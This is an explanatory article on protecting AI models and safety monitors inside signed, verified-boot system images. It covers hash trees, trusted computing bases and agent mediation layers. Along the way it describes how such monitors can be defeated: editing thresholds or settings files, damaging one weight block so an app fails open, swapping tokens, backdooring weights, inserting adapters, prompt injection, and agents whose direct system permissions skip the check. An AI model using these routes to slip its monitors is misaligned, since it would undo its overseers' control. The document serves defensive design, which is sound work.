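# AI Models and Safety Monitors in Signed, Immutable System Images

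## Background: system images, signatures, AI models and safety monitors

A phone, a car or a warehouse robot runs an operating system, the software that starts the hardware and controls what every other program on the device may do. On many devices, the maker builds all the operating system's files together, signs them with a cryptographic key and installs them as one unit, the system image. The device accepts only an image with the maker's signature, and is designed so that no program running on it can alter the image. Engineers call such an image immutable, although the maker can still replace it with a newer signed one through an update.

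That image can include an AI model alongside the ordinary code. It can also include a safety monitor, a component that checks an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions, or a user's own content, and can block them. The underlying cryptography is decades old and is not specific to AI.

### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits (32 bytes) whether the input is a one-line note or a feature film. *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, says such functions are designed to make it infeasible to find an input that produces a hash chosen in advance, or two different inputs that produce the same hash. NIST's companion standard on hash functions adds that any change to the input will almost certainly change the hash.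 So a device that holds the correct 32-byte hash can check a file of several gigabytes by computing the file's hash and comparing the two.

Anyone who can replace a file can probably also replace a hash stored next to it. A digital signature addresses this weakness. The signer has a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. In the usual scheme, the signer computes the hash H(m) of a file m and combines it with the private key to produce a signature s, which the signer distributes with the file. The device recomputes H(m) from the file it received and runs a verification procedure on H(m), s and the public key. If the check succeeds, someone with the private key signed exactly these bytes.

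According to NIST, signatures can be trusted only if the private key stays secret and nobody tampers with the public key. Anyone who has the private key can sign anything. The public key need not be secret, but an attacker who replaces the copy on a device with his own key can make the device accept anything he signs.

Certificates deal with part of the second condition. A certificate is a small file, signed by a certification authority, that ties a public key to its owner. A device that already trusts the authority's public key can therefore accept keys that are new to it. Certifying the authority's own key would require another issuer, so the chain has to stop at a key that the device accepts without any check.

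### From the chip to the system image

That last key, or the code that contains it, is the root of trust, which NIST's *roots of trust* glossary entry defines as "a starting point that is implicitly trusted". On an iPhone, according to Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices*, it is the Boot ROM: read-only code that goes into the chip during fabrication and contains the public key of Apple's root certification authority. The processor runs this code first. It checks Apple's signature on the bootloader, a program whose main job is to load the kernel, and the bootloader then checks the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, hardware and all other programs. The name for start-up of this kind is verified boot. MIT PDOS's *case study* of iOS security, by an operating-systems group at MIT, points out what the arrangement buys: Apple can update the bootloader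 and the kernel as often as it needs to, while the Boot ROM never changes. (A flaw in the Boot ROM never changes either.)

Google's Android operating system works similarly, but many manufacturers make the devices that run it. The Android Open Source Project's *Bootloader overview* describes the bootloader as each vendor's proprietary software, which verifies the partitions needed for start-up before passing control to the kernel.

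A partition is a section of a device's storage that holds one part of its software, and a partition image is a file containing a partition's complete contents. The Android Open Source Project's *Partitions overview* sorts partitions into three groups. System partitions change when the operating system does. Vendor partitions hold hardware-specific code, and some makers may never update them after the first release. The third group includes the userdata partition, which holds user-installed apps and their data.

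Android engineers use "system image" to mean the contents of the partition called system. According to Digi, a manufacturer of embedded computers, the file system.img contains Android's libraries, frameworks and default apps, while the kernel is in another file, boot.img. For questions of security, it is more useful to define the term more broadly, as all the operating-system files that the maker builds, signs and installs as a unit, however many partitions they fill.

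*The Android Platform Security Model*, a 2019 paper by Mayrhofer, Vander Stoep and other Google engineers, explains that a factory reset wipes the writable data partitions and leaves a device whose state depends only on the integrity-protected ones. The reset therefore deletes a language model that an app has downloaded but keeps one that is part of the system image, in the version installed by the last system update.

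### An AI model as a set of files

An AI model is usually stored on disk as several files. A typical example is *tinyllama*, a small language model that the user Tourist99 uploaded to the sharing site Hugging Face. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, take up 2.2 GB; at two bytes each, that is roughly 1.1 billion numbers. The tokenizer, which cuts text into pieces and gives each piece a number so that the model can calculate with it, takes up 3.62 MB. A 731-byte configuration file records the network's dimensions and settings, which a program needs in order to use the weights. Modular, an AI software company, tells developers to read this file before they write any code for a new model. Two smaller files, of 124 and 551 bytes, hold settings for generating text and a list of special markers.

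Large models are split across more files. An example in Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* totals about 29 GB and includes an index that maps each group of weights to its file. Models on phones tend to come in fewer files. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences for AI on mobile devices, describes formats such as LiteRT's .tflite and Core ML's .mlmodel that package the network's structure and weights for the device, together with extras such as labels or a tokenizer.

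More than 99 per cent of tinyllama's bytes are weights, but the small files also affect its behaviour. If someone edits the tokenizer so that "allow" and "deny" swap numbers, the model will read each word as the other, even though the weights are unchanged. A check that covers only the largest file would miss this, which is why *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents a format that puts a single signature over a list of the hashes of all the files.

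An adapter is a small file of additional weights that a program combines with a base model to specialise it, for example to summarise messages. In the common low-rank design, the program leaves a large weight matrix W unchanged and calculates with W + BA, where B and A are two thin matrices from the adapter. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With B at 4,096 by 16 and A at 16 by 4,096, the adapter contains 131,072 numbers, less than one per cent as many. Because the program applies W + BA to everything that passes through the matrix, someone who cannot alter the base model but can insert an adapter may still change a great deal of what the model does.

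### Data to the operating system, behaviour to everyone else

A model's weights are numbers that a program's instructions multiply and add, much as a photo editor's instructions work on the numbers in a photograph. The processor executes the instructions but not the weights, and operating systems base many of their protections on that difference. Apple's *Operating system integrity* describes mechanisms on iPhones and iPads that let only signed code run and prevent changes to an app's code once the system has verified its signature. (Macs are an exception, because Apple designs macOS to run any code.) An app can download a new weights file without breaking these rules, because the processor never executes the file. If weights come inside a signed app package, the package's signature protects them, but only as part of the package and not because the system recognises them as a model.

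The weights determine what the device does. The same program with a different weights file will recognise different faces or refuse different requests. Huang and colleagues call the stored model an "executable specification" for inference, which seems about right. Google (2025), announcing a software library for signing models, described models as "an uninspectable collection of weights" and said an attacker could change the weights slightly or add a backdoor, meaning new behaviour that appears only when a particular input arrives. In an example from Huang and colleagues, an attacker extracts the model from an app that recognises traffic signs, implants a backdoor, puts the app back together and then places a prepared pattern on a real sign. The user may see nothing wrong until the app processes that pattern.

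Some model formats make matters worse because they can contain code that runs when a program loads the file. The safetensors format, which tinyllama uses, avoids this, and vLLM, a program for running language models, recommends it partly for that reason. Safetensors protects the computer that loads the file but does not verify that the weights are the ones the developer trained.

### Two safety monitors

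In a simple example, an AI model plans a warehouse robot's movements, and a monitor sits between the model and the motors. The monitor has three rules: never exceed 1.5 metres per second, never exceed 0.3 metres per second when a person is within two metres, and stop if the distance sensor stops sending data. For each command, the monitor passes on the requested speed or the applicable limit, whichever is lower. An engineer can read the whole monitor in a minute and test it at every boundary without knowing how the planner works or whether it works well. To rely on the monitor, she needs a working sensor and must be sure that commands can't reach the motors any other way.

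A phone that blurs nude pictures uses an image classifier, an AI model that calculates a score between 0 and 1 for each picture. The phone blurs the picture if the score passes a threshold, perhaps 0.8. With a lower threshold, the phone will catch more nudity but also blur more harmless pictures, such as beach photos. Nobody can write down the rule that the classifier follows, so its maker can only test it by running it on many thousands of pictures that people have already labelled and counting the mistakes.

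Someone who can write to the right files can easily defeat both monitors. On the robot, changing 1.5 to 15 would be enough. On the phone, an attacker could change the classifier's weights, the threshold, or the few lines of ordinary code that call the classifier and apply the blur. Replacing the weights would be the hardest to notice, because the phone would keep scoring pictures but give nearly all of them a low score.

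### Who might tamper

The problem is to keep a model or monitor in place on a device where other software, the user or an intruder may try to change or remove it. These parties start with very different access to the device, so a protection that stops one may not stop another. Mayrhofer and colleagues give a detailed list of threats for Android, which includes most of those below.

- A remote attacker works over a network or through content. Mayrhofer and colleagues assume that an adversary controls the entire network, including the Wi-Fi access point, and that hostile media files will try to exploit the code that opens them. Such an attacker might swap a model during its download.
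- A local user has the device in hand, unlocked, often as its rightful owner: the shift manager who wants a faster robot, or the teenager who wants the blur off. Some owners root their devices, that is, they modify the system so that processes can run outside its normal confinement. MIT PDOS record that many owners of Apple's phones sought to modify the operating system simply to add features.
- A malicious app already runs on the device. It may misuse the permissions it has or exploit a bug in the kernel to gain more. Android lets users install apps from any source, so its designers have to expect this. An AI agent that can edit files and run commands starts from the same position, whether or not anybody intends harm.
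- A thief with the hardware may hold a device that is locked or switched off, and can open it and work on the storage chip directly. For devices that are switched off, Mayrhofer and colleagues reckon with attackers as capable as a nation state.
- An insider at the maker can alter a model before anyone signs it, or get the maker's signature onto an altered one.

The Android list covers only threats from outside the maker, but Google does consider insider threats to AI models. One team usually trains a large model, another fine-tunes it and a third builds it into an application, often at different companies. At each handover, a malicious employee or an intruder in the internal systems could tamper with the files.

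An attacker can also move between these positions. A remote attacker who exploits a flaw in a media library can then run code on the device, with at least the access of a malicious app. Some attacks don't involve tampering with files. Huang and colleagues separately discuss attackers who control only the input, such as someone who adjusts a nude photograph until the classifier gives it a low score.

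A transparency log is a public, append-only record of signed releases that people outside the maker can check for hidden or removed entries. Attestation lets someone far from a device check what software it is running. The device's hardware signs a statement about that software, which a remote server can use, for example, to decide whether to interact with the device.

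## When a model or a monitor belongs to the trusted base

A device's trusted base consists of the parts that must work for its security to hold. NIST's glossary entry for *trusted computing base (TCB)* defines it as the "totality of protection mechanisms within a computer system", including hardware and firmware, that together enforce a security policy. An engineer can check whether a component belongs to the trusted base by asking whether the policy would still hold if that component failed in the worst possible way.

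Security engineers call a component trusted if the policy relies on it, whether or not it should, and trustworthy if it deserves that reliance. Putting a classifier in the trusted base therefore doesn't make it more trustworthy. It adds one more component that has to work, which is why designers try to keep the base small.

Whether a model or monitor belongs to the trusted base also depends on the policy. On the phone that blurs nude pictures, the classifier belongs to the trusted base for the policy "this phone shows no unblurred nudity", but not for "no app can read another app's files", which the kernel enforces without using the classifier.

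A signed system image and a trusted base therefore overlap, but neither has to contain the other. The maker's calculator app is in the image under the same signature as the kernel, but it can fail completely without breaking either policy, provided the kernel confines it. If a language model in the image summarises messages and can only return text to the user, a bad summary is a nuisance but breaks neither policy. If the maker also lets that model delete messages, the policy "only the user deletes messages" starts to depend on a billion or so weights, even though the weights file hasn't changed.

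### Anderson's three requirements

The usual test for a component that enforces rules on other components comes from James Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), which advised the US Air Force on computers that people with different security clearances, or none, would share and program freely. His panel assumed that one of these users was malicious and already had a legitimate account, so a defence that only kept outsiders out would not help.

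The panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. One can picture the list as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and the permitted operations, such as read or write, in the cells. Anderson required three things of any mechanism that does this job:

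- It must always be invoked. If designers suspend the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the other two requirements themselves.
- It must be tamper-proof. Anderson thought this one obvious, since nobody can rely on a check that an attacker can alter.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely, because otherwise they cannot know that it works in all cases.

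The companion volume, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972), makes two of these stricter than they look. The check has to apply to the operating system itself as well as to users' programs, and "small enough" means that someone could prove the mechanism correct. Anderson did not accept break-in exercises as a substitute. If a team of hired attackers fails to get in, he wrote, one can conclude only that the security of the system is unknown. (He knew of no team that had failed.)

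Anderson's example of a system that fell short was GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell mainframe. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs had to call GCOS for input and output, and most of GCOS ran in a privileged state with the memory check switched off, so the check was not always invoked. If GCOS itself was treated as the reference monitor, then the monitor and its supporting software contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, which Anderson judged far too many to analyse completely.

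Putting a monitor in a signed, immutable image helps make its stored file tamper-proof, but the kernel still has to protect the copy running in memory. Signing doesn't help with the other two requirements, because it neither stops programs from bypassing the monitor nor makes an overly large monitor small enough to analyse.

### The argument for relying on a built-in monitor

A maker who builds a monitor into the system image wants to be able to say that the AI on the device, or the content it shows, stays within certain limits. The argument for that claim has four premises:

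1. The device runs exactly the software that the maker signed.
2. The maker signs only builds that it has approved, and can withdraw a bad one.
3. Every relevant action passes through the monitor.
4. The monitor decides each case correctly.

The limits hold if all four premises are true, but may fail if any one is false. Premise 1 depends on boot checks, premise 2 on keys, updates and the people in charge of them, and premise 4 on how a model behaves after someone has signed it. Those topics come later. Premise 3 is Anderson's requirement that the check is always invoked. It doesn't depend on cryptography, so it can be examined separately.

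An action is relevant if it could break the limit, so whether a monitor covers every relevant action depends on how the limit is stated. Suppose a phone blurs nude pictures only in the maker's own messaging app. The monitor covers every relevant action if the limit is "no unblurred nudity in Messages", but if the limit is "no unblurred nudity on this phone", it misses the browser and every app the user has installed. The maker might advertise either limit, and the signed files would be the same in either case.

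### A few rules and several hundred million weights

The warehouse robot's monitor fits Anderson's standard well. Its three rules are short enough to check completely, and the signed image keeps its code from changing. To ensure it is always invoked, the designer lets only the monitor send commands to the motors.

The distance sensor belongs to the trusted base too, however, and so does the kernel, which has to refuse motor commands from any other program. If the kernel is Linux, the trusted base includes many millions of lines of code, far more than GCOS III had. A designer can avoid trusting most of that code by running the monitor on a separate small controller that has the only connection to the motors. Another option is to use a small kernel. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which uses Anderson's requirements to grade defences for AI agents, cites the seL4 kernel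 as evidence that a real kernel can meet the demand for proof. *Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) claims to prove that a rule-checking module outside the AI can enforce its rules against even an infinitely intelligent AI. The proof assumes that the AI and the machinery it controls run on separate devices, that nobody attacks the hardware, that people can write adequate rules, and that the cryptography stays unbroken and its keys secret.

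Now suppose the monitor is a picture classifier with 300 million weights. Like the robot's rules, it can be tamper-proof and always invoked, but nobody can check it line by line. It has about a thousand times as many weights as GCOS III had instructions, and that ratio understates the difficulty, because a programmer can usually work out what a single instruction is for. Reading every weight, at one per second without a break, would take nine and a half years and would not reveal which pictures the classifier misses.

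Engineers can still analyse the code that calls the classifier and applies the blur as thoroughly as Anderson wanted in 1972, because that code can be very small. This lets them establish that the phone scores every picture and acts on every score. For the classifier, they can measure an error rate instead. Ross Anderson, a different author, treats assurance in *Security Engineering* as an estimate of how likely a system is not to fail in a particular way, and accepts failure-rate statistics as one basis for that estimate. On this view, proof is one of several ways to gain confidence in a system.

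The reply solves part of the problem. If a maker runs the classifier on 10,000 nude pictures and it misses 100, the miss rate is 1 per cent, give or take about 0.2 percentage points. That is a good estimate for pictures that resemble the test pictures, but a poor one for pictures that someone, such as James Anderson's malicious user, has chosen because the classifier misses them. Even with honest users, premise 4 becomes "the monitor decides correctly about 99 times in 100", and the conclusion is weakened accordingly. That may be good enough for blurring pictures on a family phone, but few people would accept it for a robot arm working next to them.

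Li and colleagues similarly rate monitors whose correctness depends on a model as only partly verifiable, even when the monitor runs outside the agent and the agent can neither avoid nor alter it. They also point out that a model monitoring an agent has to read a description of the action, and the agent supplies some of that text. A speed limit doesn't have this difficulty, because the robot's planner supplies only a number, which the monitor compares with 1.5.

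### Three hard cases

#### A threshold outside the image

Suppose the classifier and the code around it are in the signed image, but the threshold is in a settings file on the userdata partition so that parents can adjust it. If the file sets the threshold to 1, the phone blurs nothing, because no score is higher than 1. Every signed byte is still in place, and the monitor still scores every picture.

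According to *trusted computing base (TCB)*, a glossary entry from the telecommunications standards body ATIS, correct enforcement depends on correct mechanisms, protection that keeps them correct, and correct input of the policy's parameters. The threshold is one of those parameters, so the settings file belongs to the trusted base even though it is outside the image, as does every program that can write to the file.

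Moving the threshold into the image would solve the problem, but parents could no longer change it, and the maker could change it only through a system update. As a compromise, the signed code can set a permitted range. If the code accepts only values from 0.5 to 0.9 and uses 0.8 for anything else, the file can raise the threshold no higher than 0.9. The file is then outside the trusted base for the policy "blur everything that scores above 0.9", though it remains in the base for a stricter setting that a parent may have picked.

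#### An assistant with system permissions

A phone maker might build in an assistant that can answer questions, change settings and send messages, along with a monitor that checks each answer before it appears on the screen. The assistant calls the operating system directly when it changes a setting or sends a message, so the monitor doesn't check those actions. The phone may therefore do something its maker meant to forbid, even if the monitor judges every answer correctly.

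In Anderson's terms, the designers have suspended the check for the assistant, so it belongs to the security apparatus and ought to be small enough to analyse, which a large language model is not. GCOS III had the same problem with its privileged operating system. Giving the assistant and the monitor the same signature doesn't help, because the signature shows only that both came from the maker, and the fault is in how the maker connected them.

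One remedy is to remove the permissions. Another is to move the check from the assistant to the resources it acts on, so that a messaging service, for example, requires the monitor's approval whichever program makes the request. Designers of current agents often haven't done this. Li and colleagues found that three widely used coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, check file access in individual tools rather than for the agent's whole process. They conclude that a check outside the model prevents bypass "only for the path it covers".

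#### A signed client for a model in the cloud

Many assistants run on a company's servers, and the phone holds only a client, a program that sends the user's request and displays the reply. If the client is in the system image, the signature fixes which server it contacts and what it does with the reply. The signature doesn't fix the model, which the company can replace without changing the phone's image.

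Whether the server belongs to the trusted base again depends on the policy. Suppose the policy is that the phone displays no nude pictures, and a classifier in the signed system image checks everything the server returns. The policy then depends on the phone alone, whatever the server sends. If the policy is instead that nobody else reads the user's questions, no check on the replies can enforce it. Once a question has left the phone, the policy depends on the server, its software and the staff who run it.

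Anderson saw the same problem in the military networks of his day, where one computer accepted messages from another on the "questionable basis" that the sender was highly secure. Remote attestation can strengthen that basis by giving the phone evidence about the server's software, but the server remains in the trusted base.

### Agent mediation inside the operating system

All three cases get harder when the AI is an agent, a program that runs a language model in a loop and carries out the actions the model chooses. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) compare the model to an untrusted user of an operating system, and the runtime, the program around the model that carries out its actions, to the kernel. This comparison places the runtime inside the trusted base and the model outside it. The four agents in their case study did not maintain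 this separation, and in each one the code that controls access to files ran at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming text.

Li and colleagues made the comparison in much more detail, taking 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks, such as memory limits, audit logs and file permissions, and looking for the counterpart of each in today's agents. Only 11 carried over with essentially the same meaning, and 65 were missing. Another 26 existed in a weakened form, in which the protection depends on the model's cooperation or on a check that doesn't cover every path. The remaining 14 worked differently enough that the usual reasoning about them no longer applies. Four of the 11 that carried over were protections, and all four sit at the boundary between the agent and the computer it runs on.

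These counts depend partly on judgement, because Li and colleagues judged 84 of the mechanisms from their own reading of documentation and design. In tests of 25 mechanisms on the three coding agents, 16 results matched the analysis, 7 made a verdict more precise and 2 overturned one. The group identified what is missing but did not build a replacement. They are firm, though, that a rule written into the model's instructions, such as a request to stay in one directory, fails all three of Anderson's requirements. Designers who want to enforce a limit therefore have to do it outside the model.

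In *AgentKernel*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose a layer between agents and the ordinary kernel. Everything entering or leaving an agent would have to pass through it. The layer has four parts. The first gives each agent a cryptographic identity and records who authorised it. The second labels and filters incoming content before the model reads it. The third tracks where each item in the agent's memory came from, so that text from a dubious web page can't later be treated as an established fact. The fourth compares what a tool was supposed to do with the requests it makes to the kernel.

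Their reason for a new layer bears on premise 3. The kernel handles requests to open files and send data, and it can enforce limits expressed in those terms, but it has no information about an agent's intentions. A web page may contain text that a model wrongly treats as an instruction from its user, a problem known as prompt injection. The kernel processes that text as ordinary data that breaks no rule. So even a kernel that checks every request it receives can fail to enforce a limit stated in terms of meaning.

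AgentKernel would enlarge the trusted base by adding its new layer and a remote registry that enrols agents and issues their credentials, while the ordinary kernel stays in the base as a backstop. The registry is on another machine, so no system image on the device can contain it. Filtering content by meaning is also harder to reduce to a few readable rules than limiting a robot's speed. For now AgentKernel is mainly an argument for a design. Its stated contributions are a diagnosis of what agents lack, an architecture, a security analysis and a comparison with existing products, and include no experimental evaluation.

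*AOHP* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) goes further and presents a modified version of Android that treats agents as a normal part of the system and tries to let them use private data without seeing it. When an app displays a card number, the system stores the number in a protected vault and gives the agent a placeholder that reveals only that there is a payment card. To pay for something, the agent submits the placeholder to the trusted vault executor, which checks the policy, asks the user for approval if the policy requires it, and enters the real number in the payment form. The system also labels private data, keeps the labels attached as the data is copied and processed, and checks them before anything leaves the device.

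For the policy "the agent never sees the card number", this design takes the agent out of the trusted base. The trusted base includes the vault, the executor, the policy layer, the label tracking and the underlying Android system. It also includes the rules that recognise private data. App developers can mark sensitive fields, and AOHP uses cautious detection rules where they haven't. If those rules miss a sensitive field, the agent receives the plain text. Where the policy calls for approval, the user has to read the request before agreeing to it. Zhao and colleagues list making approvals understandable without constantly interrupting people as future work.

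Most of the AOHP measurements concern usefulness. An agent called OpenClaw attempted 30 tasks, such as creating a calendar entry or copying a phone number from a text message, with partial credit for unfinished ones. Its average completion rate was 54.44 per cent on ordinary Android and 75.56 per cent on AOHP, and it fully completed 13 tasks on Android and 20 on AOHP. On the 11 tasks it finished on both systems, it took 44 per cent less time on AOHP. These results matter indirectly for security, since makers are more likely to adopt mediation that also makes agents work better.

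The security evidence is much thinner. Zhao and colleagues wrote a test payment app, marked its sensitive fields, and ran five checks, including whether card details reached the agent only as placeholders and whether a transfer needed the user's consent. AOHP passed all five, which shows that its mechanisms work on an app whose developers have marked the sensitive fields. Existing Android apps have no such markings, so the policy has to rely on the detection rules, and the checks did not measure how often those rules are wrong.

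## How a signed image is fixed at build time and checked on the device

A maker who relies on a built-in monitor first has to know that the device runs exactly the software the maker signed. For an AI model, this means the weights must stay unchanged from the build server until a program reads them. Suppose a phone maker wants to put a language model with 3 GiB of weights (about 3.2 GB) in the system partition of an Android phone.

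### Building and signing

The maker's build tools copy the model and the partition's other contents into a file system and save the result as a partition image. They then process the image as a sequence of 4 KiB blocks, regardless of file boundaries, so the model's weights get the same protection as the camera app.

That protection comes from a hash tree, which lets a device check any one block against a single signed value. Android Open Source Project's *Implement dm-verity* describes how to build the tree for dm-verity, the part of the Linux kernel that later checks the blocks on the phone. The build tools pick a random value, called a salt, and compute the SHA-256 hash of each block together with the salt. They pack these hashes into new 4 KiB blocks, hash the new blocks the same way, and repeat until only one block of hashes is left. The hash of that block is the root hash. The tools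 write it into a short table with the salt, the number of blocks and the position of the tree. The maker signs the table, and the tools attach the table, its signature and the tree to the image.

The signature therefore covers only a short table, however large the model is. A developer who corrects a single weight after signing has to rebuild part of the hash tree. This changes the root hash, so the maker has to sign the table again.

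In the newer scheme, Android Verified Boot, a tool called avbtool creates a small separate image called vbmeta. The Android Open Source Project calls vbmeta the "top-level object for verified boot". The maker signs this image, which leads to the expected hashes of the other partitions.

### The tree for a 3 GiB model

For simplicity, suppose the model fills a partition by itself. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so a 4 KiB block holds 128 of them, and each level of the tree is 1/128 the size of the one below.

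| Level | Contents | Blocks | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weights | 786,432 | 3 GiB |
| 1 | Hashes of the weight blocks | 6,144 | 24 MiB |
| 2 | Hashes of the level 1 blocks | 48 | 192 KiB |
| 3 | Hashes of the level 2 blocks | 1 | 4 KiB |

The single block at level 3 contains 48 hashes, or 1,536 bytes, and the tools fill the other 2,560 bytes with zeros. The tree's 6,193 hash blocks take up about 24 MiB, which adds 0.8 per cent to the size of the model. Three levels are enough for a partition of up to 8 GiB, and four for up to 1 TiB.

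Suppose a program reads weight block 500,000, counting from zero. The kernel hashes the block and compares the result with entry 32 in block 3,906 of level 1. To verify that entry, it hashes the whole level 1 block and compares the result with entry 66 in block 30 of level 2. It then checks the level 2 block against entry 30 of the level 3 block, and the level 3 block against the root hash. The kernel has now computed four hashes over 16 KiB of data to accept 4 KiB of weights. The next read usually takes less work, because a level 1 block covers 512 KiB of neighbouring weights. As long as the kernel keeps that block in memory, it only has to hash the new weights.

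An attacker who opens the phone and changes a weight in block 500,000 also has to change entry 32, or the first comparison will fail. Changing entry 32 alters the hash of the level 1 block, so the attacker then has to change entry 66, entry 30, and finally the root hash. Because the maker has signed the root hash, the attacker needs either the maker's private key or a different block with the same SHA-256 hash, which nobody knows how to find.

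### From power-on to the first weight

All this assumes that the kernel is genuine and has the right root hash. In the original design, introduced in Android 4.4, the public key for checking the table was in the boot partition with the kernel. *Using KitKat verified boot* (2014) stresses that dm-verity protects nothing unless the device has first verified the boot partition. Otherwise, an attacker could install a kernel that skips the checks, or keep the kernel and replace the key with their own.

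Most manufacturers therefore burn a key into the device at the factory, where nobody can change it later. The chain of boot checks starts from this key and ends with the kernel. Small partitions such as boot don't need a tree. According to Android Open Source Project, the device typically loads the whole partition into memory, hashes it and refuses to start Android if the hash is wrong. (An old image with a genuine signature would pass all these checks, which is why Android devices also use rollback protection, the refusal to run versions older than a stored minimum.)

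dm-verity checks each block of the system partition when a program reads it. Hashing the whole partition at every start would take a long time and drain the battery, because it holds several gigabytes. Reading from storage is slow enough that the extra time for hashing each block hardly matters.

A successful start therefore shows that the root hash is genuine, but not that every block matches it. If someone damages the weights of a nudity classifier while the phone is off, the phone may start normally and detect the damage only when it needs to check a picture.

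### When a block fails the check

According to the Linux kernel documentation, a read fails if a hash at any level doesn't match. The program then gets an error instead of data. Since Android 7.0, devices can also store error-correcting data, which lets the kernel repair many accidentally corrupted blocks.

The Android Open Source Project recommends that the phone restart immediately when a dm-verity check fails. The bootloader then switches dm-verity to a mode that reports errors to programs instead of restarting the phone. The user sees a warning that the device is corrupt and, after dismissing it, can copy off any data that is still readable. The phone stays in this mode until someone installs a new system version.

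Each app has to handle the errors itself, and may carry on without the missing data if its main function doesn't need that data. The developer of a messaging app could easily decide that sending messages is the main function and blurring pictures is an extra. In that case, an attacker who can't alter the classifier could still turn it off by damaging one block of its weights, and the app would show every picture unblurred.

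The designer can prevent this by deciding in advance what happens when the monitor is missing. The app can blur everything if the classifier fails to load, and the warehouse robot can stop if it can't read its rules. dm-verity doesn't handle these cases, because it prevents a program from receiving altered weights but can't guarantee that the program receives any.

### Apple's signed system volume

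Apple builds the hash tree into the file system's metadata. Apple's *Signed system volume security* explains that this metadata includes a hash for all file data, and that each node of the tree includes the hashes of the nodes below it. The top hash, which Apple calls the seal, therefore covers every byte on the volume, including file names and folders. When a program reads data from the volume, the system hashes the data and withholds it if the result doesn't match the stored hash.

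After installing an update, a Mac, iPhone or iPad also computes the seal from the installed files and compares it with the value Apple signed. At every start, the bootloader checks the seal before handing over to the kernel. On older Macs with Intel processors and Apple's T2 security chip, the kernel does this check instead. If the seal is wrong, the device stops and prompts the user to reinstall or update the system.

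This protection, unlike Apple's code signing, applies to all data that the device reads from the volume. An AI model stored there therefore gets the same protection as the kernel's own libraries, but a model that an app downloads to the data volume does not.

iPhone and iPad owners can't turn the protection off. Mac owners can, but only if they also turn off FileVault, which encrypts their files. Apple requires this because someone could alter the unprotected system while the Mac is off, and the altered system could extract the owner's encrypted data the next time the Mac starts. So whether a Mac runs only what Apple signed can depend on a setting that the owner controls.

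### Read-only, signed, sealed and immutable

People often use these four words for the same thing, but they describe different protections.

A read-only volume is one that the running kernel will not write to. Someone who starts the computer with a different kernel can still write to it, unless encryption prevents this. Apple introduced a read-only system volume in macOS 10.15, one version before it added the seal.

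A signature protects a file only if something checks it, and the check detects only changes made before it runs. If an installer checks a signed safety monitor once and then copies it to an ordinary folder, another program with write access to that folder can later change the robot's speed limit from 1.5 to 15.

A sealed volume has one hash that covers all its contents, so any change to the contents changes the hash. But an attacker who alters the volume can compute a new hash, and the device will accept it unless it also checks a signature.

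An immutable system image combines all three protections with boot code that checks the signature on the seal. An attacker with physical access can still change the bits in the storage chip, but the device will not use them. Even unintended changes fail the check. On Android 4.4, remounting the system partition for writing made verification fail because the file system then updates its own records on the partition.

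### Verified and measured boot

In verified boot, a stage that finds a bad hash or signature refuses to continue. In measured boot, each stage hashes the next one, records the hash and starts it regardless. The record is usually in a register of a security chip. Software can't write a value of its choice to this register but can only extend it, which means that the chip replaces the old value R with

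R′ = H(R ‖ h)

where h is the new measurement, H is a hash function and ‖ means that the chip joins the two values together. The final value depends on every measurement and on their order. A modified bootloader can't erase the record of itself, because the previous stage measured it before it ran, and nobody can work backwards from R′ to a clean value. Only a restart resets the register.

Suppose the shift manager replaces the robot's monitor with one that allows 15 metres per second. With verified boot, the robot does not run the new monitor. With measured boot alone, it starts up and can drive at the new speed, and the only sign of the replacement is an unexpected number in a register. That number has an effect only if something acts on it. For example, the chip may withhold a decryption key, or a server may check the register through attestation and send the robot no jobs. Many PCs use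 both methods.

The hash tree also reduces the computation needed for measurement. A boot stage that measures the signed root hash records in 32 bytes which 3 GiB of weights the device will accept. Android has a combined value of this kind, called the VBMeta digest. The Android Open Source Project provides a script that downloads a Pixel phone's factory image, verifies it and prints its digest, so anyone can work out which value belongs to a published build.

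### Files that the device creates itself

The maker can sign only what exists at build time, but Android phones also create sensitive files later. The Android Runtime, which runs apps, can receive updates separately from the system image, and the phone may then have to recompile core system libraries for its processor. It stores the results on the writable data partition, where the maker's signature doesn't cover them. An attacker who could replace them would control some of the most privileged code on the phone.

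Android Open Source Project's *On-device signing architecture* describes how Android 12 and later versions protect these files. Two programs in the verified system image run early in start-up, before any untrusted code. The first, odrefresh, compiles the files if they are missing or out of date. The second, odsign, computes a hash for each file, lists the hashes in another file and signs the list with a key unique to the phone. At the next start, odsign checks the signature and compares the hashes. If either check fails, the programs delete the compiled files and try to recompile them. If that fails too, the phone compiles code as it runs, which is slower.

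For speed, odsign uses fs-verity, a kernel feature that builds a hash tree for a single file and makes the file read-only. At start-up, odsign compares only the root hash, and the kernel checks each block when it is read.

The scheme depends on stopping an attacker from using the key after the phone has started. Android divides start-up into numbered levels, and the phone will use odsign's key only at level 30. In one version of the design, the phone starts from a secret key K₀ and derives a new one at each level:

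Kᵢ₊₁ = HKDF(Kᵢ, fixed string)

HKDF is a standard one-way function for deriving keys. The phone encrypts the signing key with K₃₀ and erases K₃₀ when it moves to the next level. By the time a malicious app can run, the phone has only later keys, and the app can't use them to recover K₃₀. The app can't make a substitute signing key either, because odsign accepts only keys from level 30.

In this first version, an attacker who had defeated both the file system's protection and the kernel's access rules could edit the key database and create a suitable K₀. Newer security hardware prevents this attack with a type of key that the phone can create only early in start-up.

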